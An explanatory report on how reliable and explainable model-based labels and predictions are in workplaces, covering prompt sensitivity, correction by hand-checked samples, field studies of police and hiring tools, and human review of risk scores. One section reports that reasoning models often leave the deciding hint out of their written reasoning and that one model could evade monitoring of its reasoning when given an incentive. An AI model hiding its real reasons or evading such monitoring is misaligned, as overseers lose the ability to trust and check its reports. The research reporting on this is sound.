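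A researcher who wanted to cheat could have chosen among the study's models and prompts to produce a false significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. For 68% of the real differences, some combination of model and prompt reversed the direction. A reader who sees the results of only one prompt can't tell whether the researcher tried many others.

The 31% probably overstates how often the models were badly wrong. A result that is just inside the significance threshold with human labels and just outside it with model labels counts as an error, even if the two sets of labels are almost identical. Errors were most common near the threshold. However, Baumann and colleagues removed texts that human annotators disagreed about, and a company can't remove its ambiguous messages.

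### Tests with newer models

That study used models that are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated it at the same scale with current ones. Smaller tests suggest that the problem persists.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used more recent models, including GPT-5.5, to label tweets by US legislators as civil or uncivil. According to the human labels, Republicans' tweets were less often uncivil, after allowing for the legislators' gender and chamber. All ten combinations of model and prompt gave the opposite result, eight of them with statistical significance. This is a real example of the same problem as the false difference between departments. In two other datasets, on political threats in articles and on campaign advertisements, the best models came close to the human result, while several others produced too large an effect.

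For job applications, the best evidence on repeated scoring comes from Ul Haq and colleagues. They gave four models the same 572 CVs, from 11 occupations, seven times each. Each model rated a CV on seven criteria, which the researchers combined into a score from 0 to 100. They then compared each run with the CV's most common label and with a shortlist based on average scores:

| Model | "Fit" or "not fit" labels that changed | Places in the top five that changed |
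|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| JEV | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0% | 0% |

If GPT-6.1 Sol scored the same applicants again, about one of the five people on a typical shortlist would lose their place. Its scores usually varied by only a point or two between runs, but many applicants had nearly the same score, and some were tied for the last spot on the shortlist. An employer that checked only how stable the scores were would miss these changes to the shortlist.

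JEV and Laya are decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers rather than text. Such a model can be perfectly repeatable and still change its answers because of irrelevant details. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or a line about the applicant's gender, ethnicity or origin, between 12% and 24% of Laya's top five dropped out, depending on what was added. JEV's results changed much less, but Ul Haq and colleagues cite research in which it was less accurate than stronger language models at labelling text for social science.

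Random variation also makes discrimination harder to detect. The same additions removed between 4% and 15% of GPT-6.1 Sol's top five, no more than ordinary reruns changed. An auditor who scored each CV only once could easily mistake noise for bias, or overlook real bias.

Other studies suggest that scores vary more between models than between repeated runs of the same model. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), nine models' scores changed by less than a point on average when they scored an application again, but the models' average scores ranged from 2.4 to 4.4. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) compared three OpenAI models and found some disagreement among them on 39% of résumés. Two modes of the same chatbot can also differ. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), ChatGPT's fast mode gave a résumé for a personnel job an average of 83 out of 100 and its slow mode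 gave it 68, although each mode's scores were fairly consistent across runs.

How an employer asks a model to judge applicants can also affect its judgment. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 job roles. When they asked which of two applicants was better, the answer depended on which résumé came first. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a pass or fail. An employer should therefore probably score each applicant separately, or compare every pair in both orders and treat conflicting answers as a tie.

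### Checking a sample by hand

The company can correct the false difference between the office and the warehouse fairly simply. Suppose the warehouse sent 10,000 messages and the model flagged 3,000. The company picks 100 messages at random, and trained staff read them without seeing the model's labels. They typically find 12 that the model wrongly flagged and 2 that it missed, so it flagged a net 10 too many. Each message in the sample represents 100, so the company should subtract about 1,000 from the 3,000 flagged, which leaves about 2,000, or 20% of all messages.

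Design-based supervised learning, a method developed by Egami and colleagues, extends this idea to more complicated analyses. It replaces each label with:

corrected label = model's label + (R / π) × (human label − model's label)

R is 1 if a person has read the message and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the message was in the sample, here 0.01. The correction works even if the model's errors are severely biased, as long as the organisation chose the sample at random with known probabilities. The correction fails if staff read only the messages that look easiest. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) cites Egami and colleagues as showing that analysts who ignore labelling errors can get misleading estimates, confidence intervals and p-values.

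The disadvantage is a loss of precision. With 100 checked messages, the corrected warehouse figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Using the 100 human labels alone would give a margin of about 8, so the model's 10,000 labels would add very little. In the office, where the model makes fewer mistakes, they would reduce the margin to about 5.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found much the same with the legislators' tweets. The correction brought every model's estimate to within about 0.02 of the result from human labels. But with 10% of the tweets labelled by hand, the confidence interval was 0.46 wide for the worst model and 0.30 for the best, compared with 0.25 for the hand-labelled tweets alone. They acknowledge that this raises doubts about what the language models contribute.

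Baumann and colleagues also found that such corrections reduced false differences to the normal rate but could increase missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. About 10% of conclusions were false differences when they used 100 human labels and no model, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Even 1,000 human labels left an overall risk of about 20%.

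If the logistics company needs only a single yearly figure, it might do better to have staff read a few hundred random messages instead of using a model. A language model is more useful when the company needs to find the individual messages that report bullying, or when a check has shown that the model's error rates are low in every department. Fang and colleagues advise setting the required level of agreement with human labels before starting, and keeping the test messages away from anyone who is still adjusting the prompt. Otherwise the company will fit its prompt to the test messages, which is another case of leakage.

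### Combining several prompts or models

Another remedy is to ask the model several times and take the majority label. When Liu combined ten prompts, the variation between results fell by about 90% and accuracy rose by roughly 9%. This cost ten times as much, though it may still be cheaper than paying people to label the text. A majority vote also can't correct a mistake that every prompt produces.

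Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. The five best combinations of language model and prompt all mislabelled the same 298 of the legislators' tweets, about a tenth of the total. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that each pair shared, on average, 52% of their combined errors, compared with about 13% if the errors had been unrelated. Agreement among five models can therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent readers.

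RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that researchers train on their own hand-labelled examples, correctly labelled 182 of those 298 tweets. A simple majority vote would still have mislabelled all 182, because RoBERTa would have been outvoted five to one. RoBERTa also made errors of its own. In the articles about political threats, it missed 82% of the cases that human readers had marked "unclear".

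Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore prefer to use human labels to learn how much weight to give each model. With 10% of the tweets labelled by hand, a weighted combination of three models gave corrected estimates 23% more precise than those of the best single model. These estimates were about as precise as those from the hand-labelled tweets alone. The main benefit is that an organisation no longer has to guess which model will be best, but it has to run all three.

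### Saving the model and accepting a range of results

An organisation can protect itself against silent updates by using an open-weight model, which it can download and keep. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes two such models that label text according to a written policy the user supplies. If the logistics company saved one of them with its bullying policy, an auditor could run the same model years later. The company would need suitable computers, though renting them often costs only $0.50 to $1.50 an hour for the models that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested. It might also have to do without the most capable hosted models.

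Even a saved model may label the same text differently from one run to the next. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore propose that researchers run a task several times and report the distribution of results. A replication succeeds if it produces a similar distribution, within margins set in advance. For example, its accuracy might have to fall within two standard deviations of the original average, and similar limits might apply to how many labels change and how far the final estimate moves.

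This standard is often easy to meet, but a model can meet it and still perform poorly. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 in three runs on campaign advertisements.

The proposal is partly a reply to Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who argued in 2024 that commercial language models are a fragile basis for research. They had models repeat the same labelling tasks over several months, and the labels changed enough to affect statistical analyses that used them. The models' labels varied more than those from groups of online workers, except for an open-weight model run on the researchers' own computer, whose labels varied less.

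Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this but consider the comparison uneven because it used several models but only one pool of workers. A fairer test would also use several pools, such as new research assistants every month. Two trained people can also apply the same instructions differently, and one person may label the same text differently a year later.

This is a good argument against requiring identical labels from a model when nobody requires them from people. It is less reassuring about bias. If ten people each read part of the warehouse's messages, their misunderstandings may partly cancel out, but one model can mislabel the same joke every time it appears in the 10,000 messages.

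The standard also suits totals better than decisions about individuals. Two runs could produce the same distribution of scores but put different people on the shortlist, and the model usually scores each applicant only once. The employer could score each application five times and take the majority. If a single run would accept someone 80% of the time, a majority of five would do so 94% of the time. But if a single run would accept someone half the time, repeating it won't make the result any less random. A person should decide those applications, or the employer should acknowledge that it is choosing at random.

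### Do a model's written reasons explain its answer?

Unlike the 500 trees, a language model can write a fluent paragraph about why it rejected an application. But it produces that paragraph in the same way as any other text, so the explanation may be plausible without describing what led to the rejection.

Researchers can test a model's written reasons by planting something that changes its answer and checking whether the reasons mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a professor favoured a particular option. When the models switched to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the result shows that even long reasoning can leave out the factor that decided the answer.

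Roy and colleagues found more recently that models' decisions on résumés often didn't match the reasons they gave. An employer can detect such a mismatch without knowing how the model works. But even when the reasons fit the decision, they may have had nothing to do with it.

Written reasoning can still be informative. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which discusses Google's safety report on the model, Gemini 4 Argon writes readable reasoning by default. When the model had an incentive to evade monitoring of its reasoning, it often could, but this made it worse at hard tasks. That suggests written steps are more informative when a model needs them to reach its answer. Deciding whether a short message reports bullying probably takes few steps, so the reasons a model gives for such a label may be less closely tied to how it chose the label.

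It is safest to test each reason a model generates for its score. If the reason for a CV's score of 55 is that the applicant has no forklift licence, the employer can add a licence to a copy of the CV and score both versions several times. If the licence raises the average to 70, it clearly matters, but a one-point rise may be ordinary variation between runs.

An organisation can also ask the model to quote the words that support its label. If the model quotes "he said he'd break my arm", a personnel manager can see that the label is justified, whether or not those words led the model to choose it. This works less well for a message the model didn't flag, because there is nothing to quote and the manager would have to read the whole message.

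## How do staff work with predictions they cannot explain?

A personnel manager who gets a quotation along with a label can check the label in seconds, but many staff have to act on only a score or a coloured square on a map. Researchers have spent months or years watching staff do this in police stations, personnel departments, banks and hospitals. Some staff ignored the predictions or accepted them without much thought. Others edited them, and staff in one Dutch police station ended up replacing the predictions without telling their managers.

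### Predicting burglaries in the Netherlands

The Dutch police built the Crime Anticipation System to predict where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes were most likely in the coming week. Their data scientists divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and fitted a model to three years of records. Of the model's 47 features, 28 described past crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 described the population, such as the average house price. Staff saw the results for each four-hour block as coloured squares on a map.

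*Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) reports on 31 months of fieldwork that ended in April 2019, including 565 hours with the intelligence officers at a police station in a large city. The officers were back-office staff who had previously looked things up in police databases. Police managers never really looked at the map of predicted crime, so the officers had to turn it into advice and explain why a crime was likely in a particular place. The data scientists thought the officers could do this without knowing how the model worked.

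At first the intelligence officers just passed the predictions on to the managers. Every week they clicked through 168 combinations of crime type and time block and typed all the results into a list, in case one they left out came true. The managers found the lists too long and too vague to use.

The intelligence officers then asked the data scientists which features lay behind each prediction. One said that even the top three would help. They got a list of all the features, but it didn't show which ones mattered for a given square. An officer whom Waardenburg calls Fred explained why they needed to know. If a square was red because of past burglaries, patrols might deter the next one. If it was red because the residents were wealthy, the police should instead warn them to improve their locks.

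The intelligence officers could not see the reasons for the model's predictions, so they looked for some in the police files. Someone who comes home at 18:00 to a burgled house can report only that the burglary happened after they left at 08:00. The officers worked out that the model probably treated such burglaries as happening at 08:00, which would explain why it so often predicted burglaries in the morning. They suggested a different method, but the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. When an officer pointed out that the system predicted car burglaries where cars were not allowed, a data scientist insisted that the place was a car park. The officers were best placed to notice errors in the data but had no way to get them corrected.

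They did have control over what the managers saw. They cut the weekly list from an average of 28 time blocks and 56 locations to five time blocks and two locations, and deleted predictions that made no sense to them. They also added details of their own, such as outdated locks in the area or the names of possible suspects. The managers liked the new version and invited them to their meetings.

Eventually the intelligence officers stopped relying on the prediction system. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool that sorted past police reports and estimated burglary times from the whole period when the victim was out. The tool made no predictions, but the officers could see how it calculated its figures. They based their recommendations on it and their own judgement, and used the prediction system at most as a double-check. The managers got a single slide with brief advice and no source,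 and never noticed the change. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, the journal version of the study, calls the three stages messenger, interpreter and curator.

### Trust in the wrong thing

The intelligence officers' colleagues came to trust the model while the officers themselves were losing faith in it. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, and the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg points out that the fall could have had other causes, such as criminals moving to cybercrime. Even if the advice did prevent burglaries, nobody can say how much the model contributed, because the intelligence officers had been editing its predictions.

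*Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), which covers the first 23 months, reports that patrol officers came to regard the algorithm as more objective than their own experience. One patrol officer said that a neighbourhood officer was "somehow subjective" and had their own agenda. Yet the intelligence officers' advice also depended on personal judgement. Two of them once picked unfamiliar areas over the usual ones because they thought patrols would get bored of the same places.

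At one briefing, several patrol officers objected to a slide that linked a suspect to predicted nuisance, because they knew the man as a much more serious criminal. The commander overruled them because the intelligence department "must have had a good reason". An intelligence officer had found the suspect in a database and added him by hand. The developers had kept data on individuals out of the model to prevent profiling, so adding him partly undid one of their main safeguards.

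SHAP or a simpler model could not repair this loss of explainability. An auditor could rerun the saved model and get the same map, but to explain or reproduce the advice that led to a patrol on a certain street, the auditor would also need the deleted predictions, the added suspects and the Excel files.

Waardenburg observed one station closely, so the study can't show how common this was. But intelligence officers from other stations described similar difficulties at regional and national meetings, and towards the end they agreed that they needed to replace the predictions.

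### A hiring model that was meant to do without experts

The developers of a hiring model for a large international company set out to keep personnel experts "out the loop". *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, a two-year field study by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, found that the developers repeatedly excluded the experts' knowledge and brought it back in. They ended up with a process that combined machine learning with the experts' knowledge.

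The hiring model still depended on the experts. In *Hiring Algorithms*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019) describe seven months of observation at the company, which they call MultiCo. More than 10,000 people a year applied for about 100 trainee posts. Applicants played computer games that were supposed to measure their traits, and an outside vendor's software calculated how closely they matched the company's top performers. The company first had to decide who those top performers were, and it picked 40 people based on their appraisal scores. The judgement that the model was supposed to replace was therefore probably built into its label.

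Forty people is also very few for a product that claimed to assess more than 150 skills and traits. Even if top performers were no different from other staff, testing 150 traits at the usual 5% significance level would produce seven or eight apparent differences by chance.

The personnel department wanted to treat everyone alike, so it began with one fixed cut-off for rejecting applicants. That left less popular programmes short of people, so recruiters demanded a match of at least 85% for a management programme in Germany but were less strict for a programme in the UK. They also sometimes let through applicants who had just missed the cut-off. One recruiter used the wrong algorithm for an extra week, and one group of applicants skipped the algorithm. When the company's analysts wanted to compare hiring before and after the new tool, they found the data contaminated.

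The results led to an argument. Human assessors had rejected applicants with a match of 92%, while one applicant who skipped the algorithm received a job offer even though it would have rejected him. A personnel manager asked whether the tool worked, and the manager in charge of the analysis asked whether the human assessment did. Their data couldn't settle the question, because neither the scores nor the assessors' opinions measured how well anyone did the job. To find out, the company would have had to hire some people whom the tool or the assessors had rejected and track their performance.

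The staff also missed a possible warning. One applicant with a very low score registered again under another email address and scored highly. The recruiters treated this as cheating and rejected him. He may have improved with practice, but such a large change could also mean that the games didn't measure anything stable. The company could have tested this by asking a few hundred applicants to play twice.

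Like the police intelligence officers, the personnel staff seem to have gained from their position between the model and its users. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman report in *Hiring algorithms: redefining professional roles with artificial intelligence* that the staff welcomed the tool as a chance to reshape their role and did not see it as a threat to their expertise.

### Who does the interpreting in an investment bank

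Staff can lose track of how a tool works even when nobody hides anything from them. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) reports a two-year study of how four groups in an investment bank used software for financial analysis. In some groups, junior bankers ran the software and only senior bankers interpreted the results. Both juniors and seniors came to trust the calculations without understanding them. In the other groups, the juniors also interpreted the results, and the seniors gave them feedback on their reasoning and choices. These bankers understood how the algorithms in their software might affect an analysis.

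A similar split could easily arise at the logistics company. Suppose an analyst knows that the resignation model treats a blank survey answer as a sign of dissatisfaction, and a personnel manager knows that night-shift drivers never receive the survey. If the analyst only sends scores and the manager only reads them, neither will realise why the night shift appears so dissatisfied. They would probably find the reason within minutes if they went through one night-shift driver's score together.

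Shared interpretation looks like an easy remedy in Anthony's study, but the study can't prove that it works. Anthony observed the groups as they were, and bankers who were already curious about their tools may have been more likely to work this way. The difference in how the groups worked affected both their analyses and the juniors' careers.

### Checking a result without knowing the reasons

Radiologists at a US hospital made good use of a tool that gave no reasons for its results. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 radiologists in three departments over ten months. Each department had such a tool, a neural network whose results often differed from the radiologists' first opinions.

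Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly took the software's results into account. When it marked a spot they had not flagged, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, looked at the neighbouring slices and compared older scans. They either added the spot to their diagnosis or rejected it, and felt more certain either way. In the departments for breast cancer and bone age, radiologists mostly ignored the results or accepted them without much reflection.

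The lung specialists could do this because each result pointed to a place on a detailed scan that they could examine. A prediction about the future gives staff nothing similar to check. A police officer can't inspect next week's burglary, and a score of 0.71 doesn't point to anything in the route planner's file. An organisation can partly make up for this by showing staff the records behind a score, as the intelligence officers did for themselves when they searched old burglary reports. But the lung specialists had to spend extra time on every disputed result, and an employer that buys a model to save time may not want its staff to do that.

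### How the organisation adds to the opacity

Tools for explaining models often don't reach the people who use the predictions. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed people at about thirty organisations and found that most explanation tools served engineers, who used them to find faults in their own models. So an organisation can truthfully say it uses explainable AI even if its caseworkers and applicants never see an explanation.

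In *Working and Organizing in the Age of the Learning Algorithm*, Faraj, Pachidi and Sayegh (2018) look beyond Burrell's three sources of opacity to what is distinctive about learned models in the workplace. Besides the models' hidden workings, they name "comprehensive digitization", which roughly means that more of the work has to exist as data; "anticipatory quantification", that people get numbers for things they have not yet done; and "hidden politics", that the design contains value choices few people notice. Comprehensive digitization affected the Dutch police when patrol officers had to spend more time at computers, writing the reports that the model needed.

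The field studies also show several ways in which everyday working arrangements make a model harder to understand. The most obvious is buying software from a vendor, but a model built in-house can be just as opaque. The Dutch police built their own system instead of buying an American one, partly to control the data and features. This did little to help the intelligence officers understand it, because the data scientists worked in another building and met them only about twice a year.

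Staff turnover has a less predictable effect. *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (Anthony, 2018), a dissertation that includes the bank study, reports that departures prompted one group to change how it used its tools. A newcomer may ask a question that nobody has asked for years. But if the logistics company's analyst leaves without writing down why retirement doesn't count as resignation, their successor may change the label and get a different model from the same records.

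Undocumented adjustments do the most damage to reproducibility, because they can make a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose the resignation model lists 100 people. Personnel staff remove 30 who they think would never leave, and add 30 others. For a trial year, managers act on neither list, so that conversations don't affect the outcome:

| | People | Resigned |
|---|---|---|
| On the model's list and kept by staff | 70 | 21 (30%) |
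| On the model's list but removed by staff | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Added by staff | 30 | 3 (10%) |

The edited list contains 24 leavers and the original contained 30, so the changes made it worse. A company that had kept only the edited list would see 24 leavers and might blame the model. If the changes had improved the list, the company would have credited the model for an improvement that came from the staff's knowledge. It can tell whether the changes helped only if it saves both lists. It should also ask staff for a short reason for each change, because several similar reasons may point to a fault such as the 08:00 burglaries.

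Waardenburg recommends regular feedback between developers, users and the intermediaries who interpret results for users. At MultiCo, the intermediaries were a team of analysts, whose feedback led the developers to present the scores in a clearer chart. But intermediaries can also hide problems, as the police intelligence officers did, so users should be able to see the original prediction alongside the intermediary's advice.

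### Is inscrutability a choice?

Joshua Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) that software is always understandable at some level, because people design it for a purpose and make choices and assumptions along the way. Inscrutability usually results from decisions about how to build and use a system, and from who has the power to make them, rather than from technical complexity.

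The Dutch police are a good test of this claim, because everyone involved blamed the technology. The data scientists said that the model combined features in ways that probably went beyond human reasoning. Waardenburg largely accepts this and describes the boundary between the intelligence officers and the model as impassable. But the model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds there is. Like the points score, it adds up weighted features to get a probability, here the probability p of a crime:

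log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₇x₄₇

For each square, the data scientists could have added up the 28 crime terms and the 19 population terms separately, and compared each sum with its average. Suppose a square's crime sum was 1.6 above average and its population sum was 0.2 above. Its crime history would then multiply the odds of a burglary by e^1.6, or about 5, while its population would multiply them by e^0.2, or about 1.2. Fred could have seen that this prediction rested mainly on past burglaries. The software refitted the model every week and could have recalculated these two numbers each time.

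The two numbers would have been an imperfect explanation, because crime and population features overlap, which makes the split between them partly arbitrary, and neither number shows what causes burglaries. They would still have answered the question that the intelligence officers kept asking. On this evidence, Kroll is right about the police. However, the data scientists seem to have believed that the work could not be explained, and there is no sign that they wanted to conceal anything. The intelligence officers then made their own choice to keep the managers from learning where the advice came from.

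When a bank in Waardenburg's study introduced a system to detect money laundering, its developers added a tool that could list the top three indicators behind an alert, such as unusually large cash withdrawals. Experienced analysts used the indicators to put the alerts in context for their colleagues. An investigator can look up a cash withdrawal, so even a doubtful indicator gives them something to check.

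Kroll's argument is weaker for the radiologists' neural networks. The hospital could find out what data the vendor had used and how well the software did in tests, but no decision by its managers would have produced a reliable reason for each marked spot. The logistics company can likewise choose to record what its model predicts, which data it used and who changed the results, and it can choose a simpler model. But if it keeps the 500 trees, it can't choose to have a single correct explanation of why the route planner scored 0.71, because the answer depends partly on the comparison group.

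Kroll's claim therefore holds best for a system's purpose, design and use, and least well for an individual's result. Much of what went wrong in these workplaces still involved purpose, design or use. For example, staff did not need to understand a neural network to record that recruiters had changed a cut-off.

### Language models and agents

These field studies predate the widespread use of language models at work. In slides from June 2025, the AI@Work Lab (2025), a research group that includes Huysman and Sergeeva, called research on AI at work "still rather conceptual and prospective". It said empirical studies tended to look at either the whole labour market or individual tasks, and so missed what happens in a particular workplace. The same group produced the police and hiring studies, so much of the older evidence comes from a few researchers and two organisations.

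The finding that staff cannot get reasons for a prediction is the one most likely to be out of date. An intelligence officer could now give a language model the map and the police files, ask why a square is red, and get a fluent answer. The answer might help if it pointed to burglary reports that the officer could read. But a language model's written reasons can leave out what decided its answer, and here it would be explaining another model's prediction, possibly without access to that model's weights. An officer who accepted a plausible explanation might never discover the problem with the 08:00 burglaries.

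Local adjustments are probably easier to make now. MultiCo's recruiters could move a cut-off, but a recruiter who uses a language model can rewrite the whole instruction, for example by adding "prefer people who seem committed". Small changes in wording can alter the results, and colleagues may not know that their prompts differ. But software can automatically save every prompt, model version and answer, and a company that keeps these logs could reconstruct its staff's changes much more easily than the Dutch police could.

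Agents, which are language models that carry out several steps by themselves, could remove the intermediary. If an agent searched the files, ranked the employees and wrote to their managers, no personnel officer could quietly rewrite the list. The company would also lose the person who might notice that the night-shift drivers never got the survey.

The bankers' experience is more likely to carry over, because it depended on how they divided their work rather than on the type of model. If a junior employee writes the prompts and a senior one reads only the summary, neither may know enough to question the result.

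## Does human review catch a model's mistakes?

Organisations often answer doubts about a model by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. They call this human oversight, meaning that someone can understand, question and overrule the system's results. If it works, it matters less that nobody can fully explain the route planner's score of 0.71, or that an equally accurate model would have given a different one. Its success seems to depend mostly on what the reviewer knows and what the organisation asks them to do with the score.

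### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can improve on a model only by knowing something it doesn't take into account, for example that an employee the model rates as likely to leave has just bought a house near the depot. The reviewer then has to notice that this conflicts with the score, and needs the time and authority to overrule it. A personnel officer who must confirm 400 scores in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when a person has to approve every decision, a high volume of cases turns review into rubber-stamping.

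The reviewer also has to overrule the right cases, and being better than chance at this isn't enough. Take a model that gives yes-or-no answers about 1,000 people, and a reviewer who overrules 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones:

| Model's answer | People | Overruled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Right | 800 | 80 | 720 |

The review lowers the model's accuracy from 80% to 78%, even though the reviewer is three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. For review to improve on a model with an error rate of e, that ratio has to exceed (1 − e) / e. This threshold rises as models become more accurate, from 4 for this model to 19 for one that is wrong 5% of the time.

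Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output too readily. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, from errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, often after seeing the system make a mistake. The hospital radiologists who either ignored their software or accepted its results without much reflection may have shown both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

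### Two scores for the same college applicant

In 2022, admissions officers at a highly selective US university read each application alongside a score from 1 to 10. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a better score helped an applicant get in. Showing officers deliberately low scores would have been unethical, so the researchers used predictive multiplicity instead.

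They trained one model on the previous year's applicants and another on the previous two years'. The models were about equally good at predicting whom the university would admit, but they put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, a random draw decided which model's score the officers saw, and they didn't know which model it came from. Lee and colleagues then estimated what they call algorithmic sensitivity:

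sensitivity = E[Y(H) − Y(L)]

Y is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't, H is the higher of the two scores, and L is the lower. The average covers the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed. About 4.4% of them got in when officers saw the higher score and about 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and it didn't grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened.

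This mostly rules out a large effect, but the margin of error allows for a benefit of about one percentage point, which would raise a 4% chance of admission by a quarter. Such a benefit looks less likely because Lee and colleagues also found none among the 3,561 applicants to whom at least one model gave a 9 or 10, a group with higher admission rates.

The experiment shows that the officers resisted arbitrary differences between scores. It can't show that they made correct decisions, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit. The officers may have used the scores sensibly, knowing that small differences mean little, or they may have ignored the scores. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish these possibilities. They still treat the scores as affecting decisions, partly because applicants with higher scores got in more often. This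 is weak evidence, because the models had learned from the university's past decisions and would have predicted new ones fairly well even if nobody had looked at the scores.

Changing the model altered most applicants' scores but had little or no effect on their chances of admission, which is good for reproducibility. This is probably partly because experienced staff also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone.

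### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

Reviewers caught many wrong scores in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the workers saw a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances that the authorities would remove the child from home and that someone would call about the child again. If the removal score was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

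A software fault then corrupted some of the model's inputs, mainly by returning zeros for facts that were in the database. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. Their decisions seem to have been well founded, because when social workers visited the families, they offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

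The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the system wrongly flagged for investigation, compared with 66% of all the cases it flagged.

Workers weren't simply ignoring the tool. Among calls that met the standard for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% before its introduction to 71% afterwards. They were about as likely to investigate such a call even when the displayed score was far too low, so the score alone can't explain the increase. Perhaps the tool's arrival also made them look more closely at the records.

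Allegheny's workers were well placed to catch mistakes because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the records that the software had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so staff who have always worked with a score may do worse. However, most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Because De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared decisions with the score the model should have given, their study provides less evidence about cases where the model worked as designed and was still wrong.

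### Judges who overrule a risk score

Unlike the admissions officers, judges in Virginia responded to small differences in a score. The state's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s, and nonviolent offenders who scored below a cut-off were recommended for an alternative to prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, two groups that should have been much alike. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

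A likely reason for the contrast is that Virginia's score came with a recommended action. If so, predictive multiplicity is more dangerous there, because an equally accurate model could have put some defendants on the other side of the cut-off and changed their sentences. An organisation that wants its staff to resist arbitrary scores should probably avoid attaching a recommendation to a sharp cut-off.

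Virginia's judges followed fewer than half of the tool's recommendations for an alternative to prison or jail. They were particularly lenient towards young defendants, who get high risk scores because youth strongly predicts reoffending. After the courts adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

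According to the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), strict compliance with a risk-assessment tool would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. The tool led to no clear fall in reoffending, and judges seemed to use it less over time. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame, so judges' leniency towards young defendants would look like a mistake only if their sole task were to predict crime. A reviewer may overrule a score because they think it is wrong, or because they have a goal that the model leaves out.

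Discretion can also make a system less fair. In the Virginia courts where the scores had the most influence, racial disparities in sentencing increased, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Kentucky's bail reform set a default decision based on risk scores. Research that Lee and colleagues summarise found that judges replaced the default with harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

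In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers' own judgement narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases led to an investigation. The gap was 9% with their judgement, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone, according to a study by Cheng and colleagues that Lee and colleagues cite. An organisation can't assume that its reviewers will correct a model's bias, so it has to compare their decisions across groups.

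### Monitors who intervene least where the advice is worst

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in Switzerland in which reviewers knew no more than the model. The 292 participants predicted how US high-school students ranked in a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each student, they saw nine facts, such as the student's favourite subject, and a recommendation from either an algorithm or another person. The researchers chose recommendations that were almost identical between the two sources. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the recommendation unchanged and 184 could adjust it.

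People who could adjust the model's recommendations did so 63% of the time, and made the predictions slightly worse. Their average error was 18.0 points, compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't make changes. They changed 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, which were wrong by at least 26 points, and 64% of the rest. Their changes to the worst quarter were also smaller.

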